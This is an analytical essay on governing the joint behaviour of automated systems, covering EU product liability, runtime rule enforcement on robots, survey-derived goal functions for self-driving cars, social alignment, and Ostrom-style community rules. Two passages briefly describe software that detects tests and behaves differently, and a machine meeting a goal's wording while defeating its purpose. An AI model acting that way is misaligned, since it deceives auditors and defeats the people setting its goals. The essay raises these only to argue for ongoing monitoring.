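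Such a scheme is attractive because authority depends on conditions that a rule-maker can state in advance and a court can check afterwards. But it is only a conceptual model. Gharib and colleagues ran no experiment and assume that the program judges gaps better than the driver does. They also have the overall system set its own governance rules, which doesn't settle who would write them. A public authority is the obvious candidate when the car, the roadside unit and the oncoming lorry have different owners.

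### Liability after harm

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Member states have until that day to write it into national law, and no court has applied it yet. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products, so many streets will contain equipment under both sets of rules for years.

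A manufacturer must compensate people for damage that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software now counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive requires a court to weigh all the circumstances, including the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The court must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products that people are likely to use with it, including through interconnection.

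Suppose Anna buys a car charger from one company and a home battery from another. Each device measures the load on the house's connection and adjusts its power draw to use whatever capacity is left. One winter evening, both detect spare capacity at the same moment and increase their draw. Both then detect an overload and cut back, and the cycle repeats every few seconds. Although each device meets its own technical standard, together they make the voltage swing until a heat pump's electronics burn out and set fire to a wall.

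Anna has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

The damage is easy to establish because the heat pump and the wall are both property. She can also claim financial losses that follow from the fire. She could not claim for a defective charger itself, or for a higher electricity bill unrelated to physical damage. Most of the harm from joint decisions in the earlier examples, such as higher electricity prices and longer journeys, is therefore outside the directive.

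Proving a defect is harder, because both manufacturers will say they followed their standards. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle the case. Under the directive, a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that results from complying with legal requirements, but this would probably help only if the law had required the harmful design, not if a standard had merely permitted such quick reactions. Anna's lawyer would argue that chargers and batteries often share a connection, so each manufacturer should have expected another device to react to the same measurement.

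If the battery had learned its quick reactions after installation, its manufacturer might argue that the defect didn't exist when the battery went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer that can supply updates has that control.

Anna can't inspect either device's software, but under the European Union's liability directive, the manufacturers must disclose relevant evidence, such as the devices' logs, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. If one of them refuses, the court will presume that its product is defective. The logs may still not show which device started the swings. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for Anna to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must presume what she can't prove, provided she shows that it is at least likely. The manufacturers can then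 try to rebut the presumption.

Anna can sue either manufacturer or both. If both products are defective, each company can be liable for the whole loss, and the one that pays can seek a share from the other. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer. A shop can become liable if she asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. If the charger's manufacturer had built a link to the battery into its own app, the battery might count as a component of the charger, making that manufacturer liable for the battery's defects too. If Anna had connected the devices with free open-source software that volunteers wrote, she couldn't use the directive against the volunteers.

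Anna loses if the court finds that each device was safe enough, because the directive has no category for a defective combination of safe products. She would have to rely on other national law, for example by arguing that the installer was careless.

A claim against the makers of fifty batteries on an overloaded line would be weaker still. The directive's list mentions the effect of other products on the product, but not the product's effect on everything else, which is how each battery contributes to the overload. The list is open-ended, so a court could consider that effect too, but nothing in the list suggests that it should. The manufacturers could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive allows this defence, although member states can exclude it for some kinds of product.

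Even so, a company that risks paying for the whole loss has a reason to test its charger with other companies' batteries before there is a fire.

### Enforcing written rules while a system runs

A program can also enforce rules at the moment a system makes a decision. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that makes a robot follow written social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. Each rule consists of an instruction and its exceptions. One, slightly shortened, reads: if a person asks for the user's medical data, share the data, unless the user has not consented or the person is unauthorised, in which case refuse and explain why.

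Experts first agree on the rules in ordinary language. Software then translates them into a formal model, which engineers check for contradictions, such as orders to open and close a door at the same time. While the robot works, a separate program called the enforcer translates sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules, for example by classing a room at 26 °C or above as too warm. The enforcer then works out which instruction applies and sends it to the robot, which carries it out instead of what it had planned.

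The rules are in a separate file, which engineers can replace while the robot is running, without changing the robot's program. This would suit a regulator, since an amended rule could reach every machine as an update.

De Sanctis and colleagues used the test case of a robot, governed by nine rules, that helps people with diabetes to exercise and follow a diet in a rehabilitation centre. They generated 750 random combinations of conditions and ran them on a small wheeled robot with simulated sensors and actions. The enforcer chose the expected instruction every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. That is easily fast enough for the I-24 signs or the safety program in the Belgian houses.

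The researchers then created 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It stayed below 300 milliseconds for about half of the sets, including some with around 300 clauses. The researchers also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, although that prototype could not yet handle the rules' time limits.

The perfect score means that the enforcer applied the rules as written, which is not the same as treating patients well. The rule for training sessions is a good example. If the patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions:

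1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them to continue.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The enforcer considers each exception only if the previous one applies, so a patient who completes every repetition gets the next exercise even when in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. That may be the right choice, but the outside reviewers of the rules were four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, a narrow group to decide when a patient should see a nurse. A public authority would at least have to defend the order of the exceptions publicly.

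All of these tests involved a single robot. Two robots from different companies might share a room, one with a rule to close the door for privacy and the other with a rule to open it when the room is hot. Each company's rules could pass the check for contradictions, but one robot would keep closing the door and the other would keep opening it. Someone would need access to both sets of rules to find the conflict in advance, and a public authority could demand that access.

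### Approving combinations

The main objection to common public rules is that regulators approve one product at a time, while the problems come from combinations of products. Ten models each of battery, charger and heat pump can form 1,000 combinations. If four software versions of each model are in use, there are 64,000. No laboratory could test them all, and the next update would make some of the results obsolete.

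Defenders of approval reply that authorities can require tests of whole systems. The European Union's machinery regulation already does something like this. If a company arranges several machines to work as one towards the same end, the law treats them as a single machine. A typical case is a production line with a conveyor, a robot arm and a press from three suppliers. The risk assessment must cover the interactions between the machines, and each machine's stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

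Experience supports the reply. The Belgian researchers found the flaw in their safety program only when real equipment ran together, and the I-24 team already tests each release on live data from the whole road.

But the production line and the motorway each have somebody in charge of the whole system. On a street of houses, nobody set up the batteries to work together, and each one operates to lower its own household's bill. Nobody therefore has a duty to assess their combined behaviour, even though joint decisions are hardest to supervise in cases like this.

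An authority could fill this gap by making the network operator responsible for the street and requiring it to test the most common combinations. The authority could also limit the combined effect directly, as the German cap does. The cap seems better for preventing overloads because it also works for combinations nobody has tested. However, it limits only the quantity someone thought to measure, so a cap on total power might not have stopped the rapid swings in Anna's house.

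Common rules also create a danger, because they make equipment behave alike. Germany once required solar inverters to switch off at the same grid frequency, and data centres in the United States have disconnected together during a disturbance. An authority needs to find out what happens when every device responds at once before it prescribes that response.

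## The case for goals set by society and revised through feedback

An authority can test what fifty home batteries will do to a power line, but tests can't settle how much more the households should pay for electricity to protect the line, because that depends on what people care about. On I-24, a few researchers made a similar choice when they decided how much safety and mobility would count in the reward. Supporters of goals set by society want the public to make these choices. Machines would then work out how to meet the goals, and people would change the goals if they didn't like the results.

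The approach is appealing for joint decisions because nobody has to predict exactly what the machines will do together. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) accepts that there is no simple answer to how small actions add up across a whole system, and treats feedback as a practical way to cope. Engineers need technical feedback to find the causes of bad behaviour, and the people affected need channels for questions and appeals.

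### Society in the loop

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, starts from the idea of a human in the loop, such as a pilot who watches over an autopilot. The pilot can correct the autopilot's mistakes and be held responsible if something goes wrong. This is enough when everyone on board wants the same thing, which is to land safely, but not for software that runs millions of self-driving cars. A supervisor could check that the cars follow their instructions, but would have no special right to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear to keep passengers safer.

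Rahwan therefore borrows the social contract from political philosophy, the idea that a government is legitimate because the people it governs consent to its power in return for the benefits of cooperation. He defines society in the loop as human in the loop plus a social contract. The people affected have to agree on how to trade one value against another, who benefits, and who bears the burdens. They then have to check that the machines' behavior matches the agreement.

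Speed limits are one of his examples. A limit of zero would prevent every crash but make the road useless, so regulators look for a balance that the public can accept, and they keep learning. This is harder with a car's software, which contains many design choices that shift risk between people instead of a single number. A system that learns may also move away from the trade-off its programmers intended.

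One way to negotiate is to ask people. The Moral Machine, an online survey Rahwan helped create about dilemmas for self-driving cars, had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. He also describes a method by the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking gives the passenger a 1% risk of injury and the pedestrian 9%, while swerving gives each of them 6%. Braking has the lower total, 10% against 12%. Under Leben's method, the car should swerve, because the person at greatest risk then faces 6% instead of 9%.

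Rahwan would have auditors check compliance by watching what a system does, since its source code reveals little about its behaviour. This suits joint decisions, because nobody could find the evening peak by reading one battery's program. Auditors could run simulated traffic to see whether a car's software puts pedestrians at too much risk. But software might detect the test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests, so monitoring would have to continue on real roads.

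An old objection is that the public knows too little to make policy. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that nobody can be fully informed about every question. Rahwan largely agrees, but replies that experts can't dictate values either. On a motorway, this suggests that the public should decide how much delay to accept to prevent a crash, and engineers should decide how to use the signs to achieve that.

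### Turning values into a goal function

A machine can't act on an instruction to balance safety and convenience until somebody turns that instruction into numbers. Researchers at Utrecht University and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have worked on this problem for years. Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argue in *Telling autonomous systems what to do* that nobody can write a procedure for every situation a machine might meet, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. They want people to supply a goal function instead, a formula that scores possible outcomes so that a machine can choose among them.

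Elands, Huizing and colleagues, who write mainly about military systems, explain the idea with a car that takes a passenger from A to B. The function weights travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety. The car predicts how each route and driving style would affect all four, adds up the weighted results and picks the option with the highest score. The same weights can lead to a different route when traffic is heavy.

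Written rules like those for the rehabilitation robot can conflict, and somebody must then decide which one takes priority. A goal function resolves conflicts by adding up scores. But Elands and colleagues accept that people understand written rules more easily and can usually see when a machine has broken one. They suggest combining the two, with a few hard-coded rules setting red lines and the goal function governing everything else.

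The proposal also requires engineers to keep a machine's goals separate from its methods. *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*, by Aliman, Kester and colleagues, is named for this separation. Public officials could then set the goals while manufacturers remain responsible for the methods. The optimising controller in the Belgian houses roughly meets this requirement, because engineers could give it a new objective, which it would use for planning at the next step. The I-24 policy doesn't, because its training fixed its goals along with its methods.

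### What the function should score

The group proposes augmented utilitarianism for deciding what to score. Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its outcome, usually the happiness it produces. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, would have the function score the whole event, including who acted, what they did, what happened and how the people judging it experience it. Most people judge a death caused by a car that ran a red light differently from a death in an unavoidable accident, but a score based only on the number of deaths would treat them alike.

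Augmented utilitarianism is a structure that a society fills with its own values, rather than a theory of what is right, despite its name. Aliman and Kester designed it partly to prevent machines from satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. In a well-known example, a machine told to make people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. A function that also included how people feel about the method would give that plan a very low score.

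In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) add that any such function could be wrong, however carefully people write it. They therefore want engineers to design it from the start to be updated through what they call a socio-technological feedback loop.

### The feedback loop, step by step

Kester and others first worked out much of the loop for the armed forces, and Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024), in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, follow it from governance to operation. For a civilian system such as a fleet of self-driving cars, the group's accounts together give roughly these steps:

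1. Researchers ask people to choose between possible outcomes, and estimate how much weight they give to each consideration.
2. The legislature reviews the weights, removes any that conflict with the law and adopts a goal function that anyone can inspect.
3. The organisation that will run the system adds its own goals, such as short journeys, within the limits the legislature has set.
4. The manufacturer builds the system and tests whether its choices match the goal function.
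5. In operation, the system predicts the results of the actions open to it and carries out the one with the highest score. It also records what it expected from the alternatives.
6. The public judges the results and the reasons for them. If someone may have broken the law, a court uses the records to decide who is responsible.
7. The legislature revises the goal function, and the cycle starts again.

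Having the legislature write the goal function is a good answer to the complaint that nobody is responsible for what machines do together. If a car departs from the function, the manufacturer has to explain why. If every car follows it and the result is still bad, the function is at fault, and the legislature is responsible for it. But this only works if the function scores the joint result. If it scores each car's journey separately, nobody is responsible for the traffic jam, just as nobody is responsible for what fifty separate battery programs do together.

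### What people on a Dutch campus chose

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, carried out the first step for self-driving cars. They recruited 89 people on a university campus, 78% of them students, and excluded two after attention checks. Each participant responded to 24 of 30 written scenarios. In each one, the car faced an unavoidable dilemma, and the participant could choose one of two actions or have the car do nothing.

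Six attributes described the results of each action: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action and environmental harm. Each had four levels. For legality, these were obeying every rule, briefly entering a bus lane, speeding by 10 to 20 km/h, and committing a severe violation such as running a red light.

In 12 "critical" scenarios, both actions led to severe injury or death, and in the other 18, both led to a minor injury or none. If the researchers had offered a choice between severe and minor physical harm, participants would probably have avoided the severe harm every time and ignored the other attributes.

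To estimate the weights, the researchers used a multinomial logit model, a standard statistical model of how people choose. Each attribute level has a weight, and an option's score *U* is the sum of its weights, plus a constant for the option's place in the list. The probability that someone chooses option A over option B is

*P*(A) = exp(*U*(A)) / [exp(*U*(A)) + exp(*U*(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*U*(A) − *U*(B)))]

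where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. A third option, such as doing nothing, adds another term to the first denominator. Only the difference between two scores matters when people choose between them.

In an invented example, a car can either brake hard, which scores −1.2, or briefly enter a bus lane, which scores −0.4. The bus lane scores 0.8 higher, so the model predicts that people will choose it 1 / [1 + exp(−0.8)] of the time, or about 69%. With equal scores, the split would be 50–50, and with a difference of 2, it would be 88–12.

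The table shows how much an option's score fell in the study when one attribute changed from its mildest level to its most serious. For responsibility, the change was from a fully responsible victim to a blameless one, and for age, from a victim over 80 to a child. In critical scenarios, physical harm ranged only from severe injury to death, and psychological harm from moderate distress to severe trauma.

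| Attribute | Fall in critical scenarios | Fall in other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Psychological harm | 0.55 | 2.01 |
| Victim pushed into danger instead of fully responsible | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| Victim a child instead of over 80 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Illegality of the car's action | 1.87 | 1.01 |
| Environmental harm | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The formula predicts that if two actions in a critical scenario differed only in that one involved a severe traffic violation, people would choose the illegal one about 13% of the time. Yet only 13% of participants said a car should always take legality into account, and 21% said it never should. The researchers prefer to infer values from choices because people often struggle to explain what they care about.

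The finished goal function has two stages. If only one of the two actions leads to severe physical harm, the car takes the other. Otherwise, it adds up the weights and takes the action with the higher score. The first stage will often matter most, but the main experiment couldn't test it because no scenario offered that choice. The researchers based the first stage on what they observed in a pilot study with ten people.

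### How good is 63.8%?

The model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between two actions, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 66.6% across five rounds of testing. In each round, the researchers fitted the model to four-fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest.

This was an easier test than a car would face. Each person gave 24 answers, but the five parts of the data contained 417 or 418 each, and neither number is a multiple of 24. The researchers must therefore have split the data by answer rather than by person, so the same people, and almost certainly the same 30 scenarios, were in both the fitting and the testing data. The result shows how well the model predicts more answers to familiar dilemmas, whereas a car would keep encountering new ones.

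Some individual weights are also doubtful. The critical model at first had 23 numbers estimated from only 12 scenarios, and many of the estimates were so closely linked that the data couldn't separate them. This version deducted 1.71 points from an action for entering a bus lane and 1.24 for speeding through a residential area, so a car using those weights would choose speeding over entering the bus lane. Gros and colleagues cut each model to about 14 numbers before testing it, and they present the result as a starting point for further work.

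Part of the error comes from disagreement among participants. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.29, below the usual minimum of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. As a rough calculation, if both actions were equally popular overall, an alpha of 0.29 would mean that someone who always guessed the majority's choice would be right at most about 77% of the time. No single set of weights could do better with these participants. Since the model falls well short of 77%, it also misses some choices on which most of them agreed.

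Gros and colleagues still have good grounds to say that people's moral choices contain patterns that a formula can capture. Their planned next step is to show participants the decisions the function would make, which they had not yet done. The study therefore provides evidence about the measuring part of the loop but not the correcting part.

### Whose preferences count

Four-fifths of the participants were aged 18 to 24 and none was over 54, yet they helped decide how much less the death of a person over 80 should count than the death of a child. Only 8% travelled mainly by car, so the sample also included few people likely to ride in the vehicles.

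The researchers reply that they only wanted to show that the method works, and that others can repeat it with different populations. They expect the weights to vary between countries and would let each country have its own. That is fair, because a larger and better-chosen sample would fix the problem. It wouldn't remove the disagreement, though, and the researchers note that people in a more varied sample might agree either more or less.

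People also answer differently depending on whether they imagine themselves in the car. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* warns that buyers are likely to want more self-serving ethics in their own car than they recommend for cars in general. A survey about cars in general might therefore produce a goal function that few buyers would accept in their own car.

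Many participants thought it wrong to favour younger victims, yet their choices favoured them. A goal function that follows people's choices would therefore contain a principle that many of them reject on reflection. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach that some scholars recommend, in which experts' judgement supplements ordinary people's intuitions. In the feedback loop, the legislature could remove the age weight, but it would have to decide for itself which preferences should count, because survey results can't determine that.

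### Averages and minorities

In the invented example, 69% of people chose the bus lane and 31% preferred hard braking. The model predicts that split, but the car always takes the action with the higher score. Every car with this goal function therefore enters the bus lane every time, and none brakes hard as the 31% preferred.

An average of people's preferences can match no one's. Suppose half the residents of a street would give heat pump noise at night a weight of −2, because they sleep badly, and the other half would give it 0. A function with a weight of −1 would allow too much noise for the light sleepers and be needlessly strict for everyone else.

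Gros and colleagues suggest looking for groups whose members agree more closely and writing a separate goal function for each. This could work well for private matters, such as how gently a car brakes for its own passenger, but it can't work when people share the result. A motorway sign shows everyone the same speed limit, and a neighbour's loud heat pump keeps light sleepers awake even if their own runs quietly.

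Rights protect minorities better. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe them as a common way for a society to settle what it agrees on while leaving room for disagreement elsewhere. In a machine, a right would work as a constraint. Under the German guarantee of 4.2 kW, for example, a household keeps that minimum even if all its neighbours want to take it away.

### Why rankings may not combine

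Even a perfect survey of everyone might not produce a ranking for the group. Suppose three households share an overloaded power line and are considering equal cuts, higher prices at peak times, or taking turns.

| Household | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Equal cuts | Higher prices | Taking turns |
| 2 | Higher prices | Taking turns | Equal cuts |
| 3 | Taking turns | Equal cuts | Higher prices |

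Of three households, two prefer equal cuts to higher prices, two prefer higher prices to taking turns, and two prefer taking turns to equal cuts. Each remedy loses to another, so the majority has no favourite. If the households vote on two remedies and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this problem with voting in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that it isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more people wants a rule that turns any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. The rule must rank X above Y if everyone prefers X to Y, and its ranking of X and Y must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow showed that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always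 prevail, meet these conditions.

A goal function estimated from a survey ranks every option consistently because each gets a score. It avoids Arrow's conclusion by breaking the last condition. All the answers go into the same weights, so the ranking of X and Y also depends on what people said about other options. A different set of 30 scenarios might have led Gros and colleagues to a different verdict on the same dilemma, even if nobody's opinion of that dilemma had changed. This dependence may be acceptable, but it gives whoever writes the questionnaire a lot of power.

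Korinek and Balwit reply that a machine doesn't need a complete ranking and can follow a partial one that covers only the choices on which people broadly agree. All three households would presumably prefer any of the remedies to losing power altogether, so a machine should never let the line fail. The partial ranking doesn't determine which remedy to choose. Korinek and Balwit would leave the operator free to make some such choices and have public institutions settle the rest.

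Aliman and Kester think a machine should ask a person when its goals don't settle a high-stakes choice. That is reasonable when the street chooses between remedies, which it does once, but not for decisions in the fast inner loop. They also respond to separate impossibility theorems, about ranking populations of different sizes, by including the judges' own perspective in the score. This doesn't address Arrow's theorem, because the judges would still have to combine their different rankings.

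### When the system changes what people want

Living with a system can change people's opinion of it. Rahwan's example is privacy, where people came to accept much more exposure because smartphones and the internet were so useful. Supporters of feedback see this as a reason to keep asking people what they think. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly recommends continually re-examining the relationship between actions and goals instead of fixing values in advance. It draws on cybernetics, the study of how systems respond to feedback.

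Approval then becomes weaker evidence. If drivers dislike a longer rush hour in the first year and accept it in the third, they may have learned that the road is safer, or they may have got used to the queues. Asking them again won't show which explanation is right. Measuring crashes and delays the same way throughout would help people see whether the results had improved or only their opinion of them had.

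Aliman and Kester would also let people experience possible futures in virtual reality before choosing, since people are bad at predicting how much they will like something. This could be very useful for judging joint results, because few people can picture what a new rule would do to a whole city's traffic. But Gros and colleagues cite evidence that more immersive formats often make people's moral choices more utilitarian, and they chose written descriptions partly to avoid such effects. So the people who design the simulation would influence the values they were trying to measure.

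All these replies depend on society revising the goals before the harm is done. Aliman and Kester admit that people may understand a machine's reports too late to act on them. A later section examines when correction can work in time.

### From one car to many

Every scenario in the Dutch study and every dilemma in the Moral Machine concerns one car's choice. Simply adding up the answers doesn't show what people want from traffic as a whole. Someone may reasonably want a car to brake whenever a pedestrian comes near the kerb, but still object if thousands of cars doing so bring the city centre to a standstill.

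The six attributes can't represent that objection, because they leave out delay, which the researchers had on a longer list, and don't count how many people an action affects. On I-24, the main trade-off is between a small delay for tens of thousands of drivers and a serious crash for a few. The campus goal function would score the crash but not the delay.

A survey about joint behaviour would have to describe results for the whole road or street. Respondents might say whether they would accept 30 more minutes of congestion each day in return for one fewer crash a week, and whether their answer depends on who sits in the queue. The surveys of delay and safety that Gu and Han recommended for I-24 would be a start, because travellers would answer questions about the combined effect of all 67 signs.

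### Serving the operator, or everyone

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment, which helps describe what goes wrong in moving from one machine to many. A system has direct alignment if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. It has social alignment if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on other people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated.

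One of their examples is a social network that recommends posts to keep users engaged and makes them more politically polarised as a result. If the owner is dismayed, the software has failed at direct alignment, because it did something its operator didn't want. If the owner knows and doesn't care, the software is doing what its operator wants but has failed at social alignment. Better engineering may help a dismayed owner, but an indifferent one has no reason to change anything, so the remedy has to come from outside, through social pressure, law or taxes.

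Korinek and Balwit's examples mostly involve one system with one operator. Joint decisions widen the gap between direct and social alignment, because several systems can cause harm together even though none causes a noticeable part of it alone. Suppose a street has fifty home batteries and its power line can carry 120 kW. Forty batteries can charge at once, but all fifty draw 150 kW and overload the line. If one household then switches its battery off, the load is still 147 kW, so every owner can truthfully say that switching off their own battery would not prevent the overload.

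Better direct alignment makes this worse. Fifty batteries that reliably find the cheapest hour will all charge at once, whereas a battery that misses it helps to spread the load. Korinek and Balwit recommend assessing the effects of AI systems with broad impact, but such an assessment of one battery would find nothing wrong unless the assessor also asked what happens when everyone has one.

Korinek and Balwit describe two ways to apply society's norms. Society can bind only the operators and rely on them to control their machines, or it can also impose norms directly on the machines. Binding the operators does little on this street, because no household is breaking a norm. A direct limit on the batteries would work better. So might a fee that rises with the load on the line, which would make the neighbours' problem part of each battery's objective. Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes to bans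 when an activity is harmful only in excess, as it is here.

Giving every battery the same social goal would not be enough. Suppose all fifty have a goal function with a heavy penalty for overloading the line. If each one detects at midnight that the line is full and waits until one o'clock, the overload moves to one o'clock. The batteries also need a coordination protocol that sets the order in which they charge, and a household that has to go last may reasonably ask who chose that order.

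Korinek and Balwit expect agreement to shrink as groups grow, so fifty households might agree on a charging order that a whole country would argue about for years. People who want those affected to write the rules themselves start from this possibility.

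## The case for rules made by the people affected

The fifty households on an overloaded power line know things that no legislature does, such as who works nights and whose heat pump keeps the neighbours awake. Supporters of self-made rules want those households to decide how to share the line, check that everyone keeps to the agreement, and change it when it stops working. The batteries and chargers would then follow the households' rules instead of their manufacturers'.

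### What Ostrom found

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a limited resource will use it up, because each gains from taking more while everyone bears the loss. Many readers concluded that only a central authority or private ownership could save the resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared resources and found that many had looked after them for generations without either. *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources* (Pitt and Diaconescu) mentions irrigation systems in Spain and forests in Japan. The users had made their own rules, watched each other and changed the rules when conditions changed. Ostrom won a share of the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for this work.

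Other communities tried the same thing and failed. By comparing the two groups, Ostrom arrived at eight principles that lasting arrangements tend to follow:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. The people whom the rules affect take part in changing them.
4. The users do the monitoring themselves or appoint the people who do it.
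5. Penalties start small and grow with the offence.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities respect the community's right to make its own rules.
8. Small communities form part of larger ones, with rules at each level.

Ostrom also sorted rules into three levels. On a street with shared power, an operational rule determines who may charge tonight. A collective-choice rule determines how operational rules are chosen, for instance by majority vote. A constitutional rule determines who may take part in setting the collective-choice rules. The lower levels are easier to change, so the charging order could change every week while the voting system stays the same.

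### Rules that software can execute

Neighbours can't meet every time a battery starts to charge, so if the rules they make are to govern machines, software has to apply them. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis wrote the first six principles as logical rules that a computer can follow. They tested the rules on simulated agents, which are programs that each pursue their own goals.

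The key idea is institutional power. When the chair of a meeting declares a motion carried, it is carried, but the same words from the back row change nothing. Pitt and colleagues therefore keep apart what an agent can physically do, what it has the power to do and what it has permission to do. An agent can physically take more than its share. A gatekeeper may have the power to expel any member, but has permission to use it only against a member with enough offences. The right to vote, in slightly simplified form, is:

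agent A has the power to vote on issue M ← the ballot on M is open, and A is a member, and A has not yet voted on M

There are four roles. Members use the resource, a gatekeeper admits and expels them, a monitor reports on them, and a head runs the ballots and hands out the resource. For a street that shares electricity, the rules would work like this:

1. The head opens a ballot on how to share the supply. Most households vote for a ration, and the head has an obligation to declare that result.
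2. A household asks for 6 kWh. The ration is 4, so the head allocates 4.
3. The household takes 6 anyway. The monitor, who must also be a member, reports it.
4. The household's offence count rises to one, and the head suspends its right to ask for power.
5. The household appeals. If the head upholds the appeal, the suspension ends and the count goes back to zero.
6. If the offences continue, the gatekeeper may expel the household, either alone or after a vote, depending on the method in force.

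The head appoints the gatekeeper and the monitor, counts the votes, imposes the penalties and judges appeals against them. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that every organisation, however democratic at first, ends up controlled by a few people who run it for themselves. A street that copied this scheme directly would make such a takeover easy. Pitt and colleagues fix the head's role to keep the model manageable, and they note that in practice members would choose the head under a separate set of rules. A real street should also have someone other than the head judge appeals.

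### What the simulation tested

One hundred member agents drew on a pool of up to 10,000 units. There were also 20 outsiders nearby, half of whom stole from the pool. Members asked for about 4,500 units in total at each step. In lean periods the pool regained at most 3,500, so the members had to save in good times or hand out less in bad ones. They could choose between a queue, which gives those at the front everything they ask for, and a ration.

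The researchers first made every member honest and added the principles step by step. With only a strict watch on outsiders, the pool ran dry after about 140 steps in all 100 trials. Adding an allocation rule more than doubled the lifespan in a fifth of the trials. Once the members could also vote on the rule, every trial ran to the end.

That comparison wasn't equal. The members voted at every step, while the outside authority that chose for them in the other trials used the same reasoning but reviewed the rule only every 50 steps. An authority that reviewed it at every step might have done just as well, so the result supports quick adjustment more than it supports self-government. If local people can adjust rules quickly, that is still a real advantage, given that Germany's regulator took about a year to settle its rules on cutting household consumption.

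Voting no longer saved the pool when half the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their allocation and some others took the wrong amount by mistake. The pool ran dry before step 140 in four-fifths of the trials. Pitt and Diaconescu report that the agents sustained the resource better, and kept more members, as the researchers added more of the principles. The later principles cover monitoring, penalties and appeals. Each monitoring check on a member used 50 units, as much as a member typically asked for in one step.

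### Three households and 12 kWh

A resource can last for years under rules that treat some users badly. Suppose three households share 12 kWh from their solar panels and a common battery. They contributed 2, 6 and 4 kWh but need 8, 6 and 4, a total of 18.

| kWh | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Contribution | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 |
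| Shares by need | 5.3 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Shares by contribution | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Even mix of need and contribution | 3.7 | 5 | 3.3 |

These rules are all easy to program, and each allocates exactly 12 kWh, so an engineer has no technical reason to prefer one. But household 1 gets more than two and a half times as much under one rule as under another. Choosing the rule is therefore the political decision, and a manufacturer that ships one of the rules as the default setting has already made that decision.

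Voting doesn't solve the problem. If each household votes for whichever rule gives it more power, sharing by contribution beats both sharing by need and the even mix by two votes to one. Household 1 then gets a quarter of what it needs. It may contribute little mostly because its roof faces north, and need more because someone at home is ill.

Need is no easier to measure. If household 1 claims to need 12 kWh instead of 8, its share rises from 5.3 to 6.5 kWh when energy is divided by need.

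### Letting claims compete

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed seven principles that people have used to divide things: equality, need, productive contribution, effort, social usefulness, supply and demand, and ability or merit. He found each inadequate alone and thought it a mistake to look for one correct rule. In his view, people should ask which claims are legitimate in the situation at hand and how to reconcile them.

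Pitt, Busquets and Macbeth built a simulation around this idea, which Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Distributive Justice*, explain in slides for a course. It extends a standard game about free riders. In the basic game, each of *n* players has one unit and chooses how much of it, *r*, to put into a common pool. Player *i*'s payoff is

*u*ᵢ = (α/*n*) × (sum of all contributions) + β × (1 − *r*ᵢ)

where α is greater than β but α/*n* is less than β. With four players, α = 2 and β = 1, everybody gets 2 if all contribute fully and 1 if nobody does. But a player who keeps the unit while the other three contribute gets 2.5, and the contributors get 1.5. Each player is therefore better off contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

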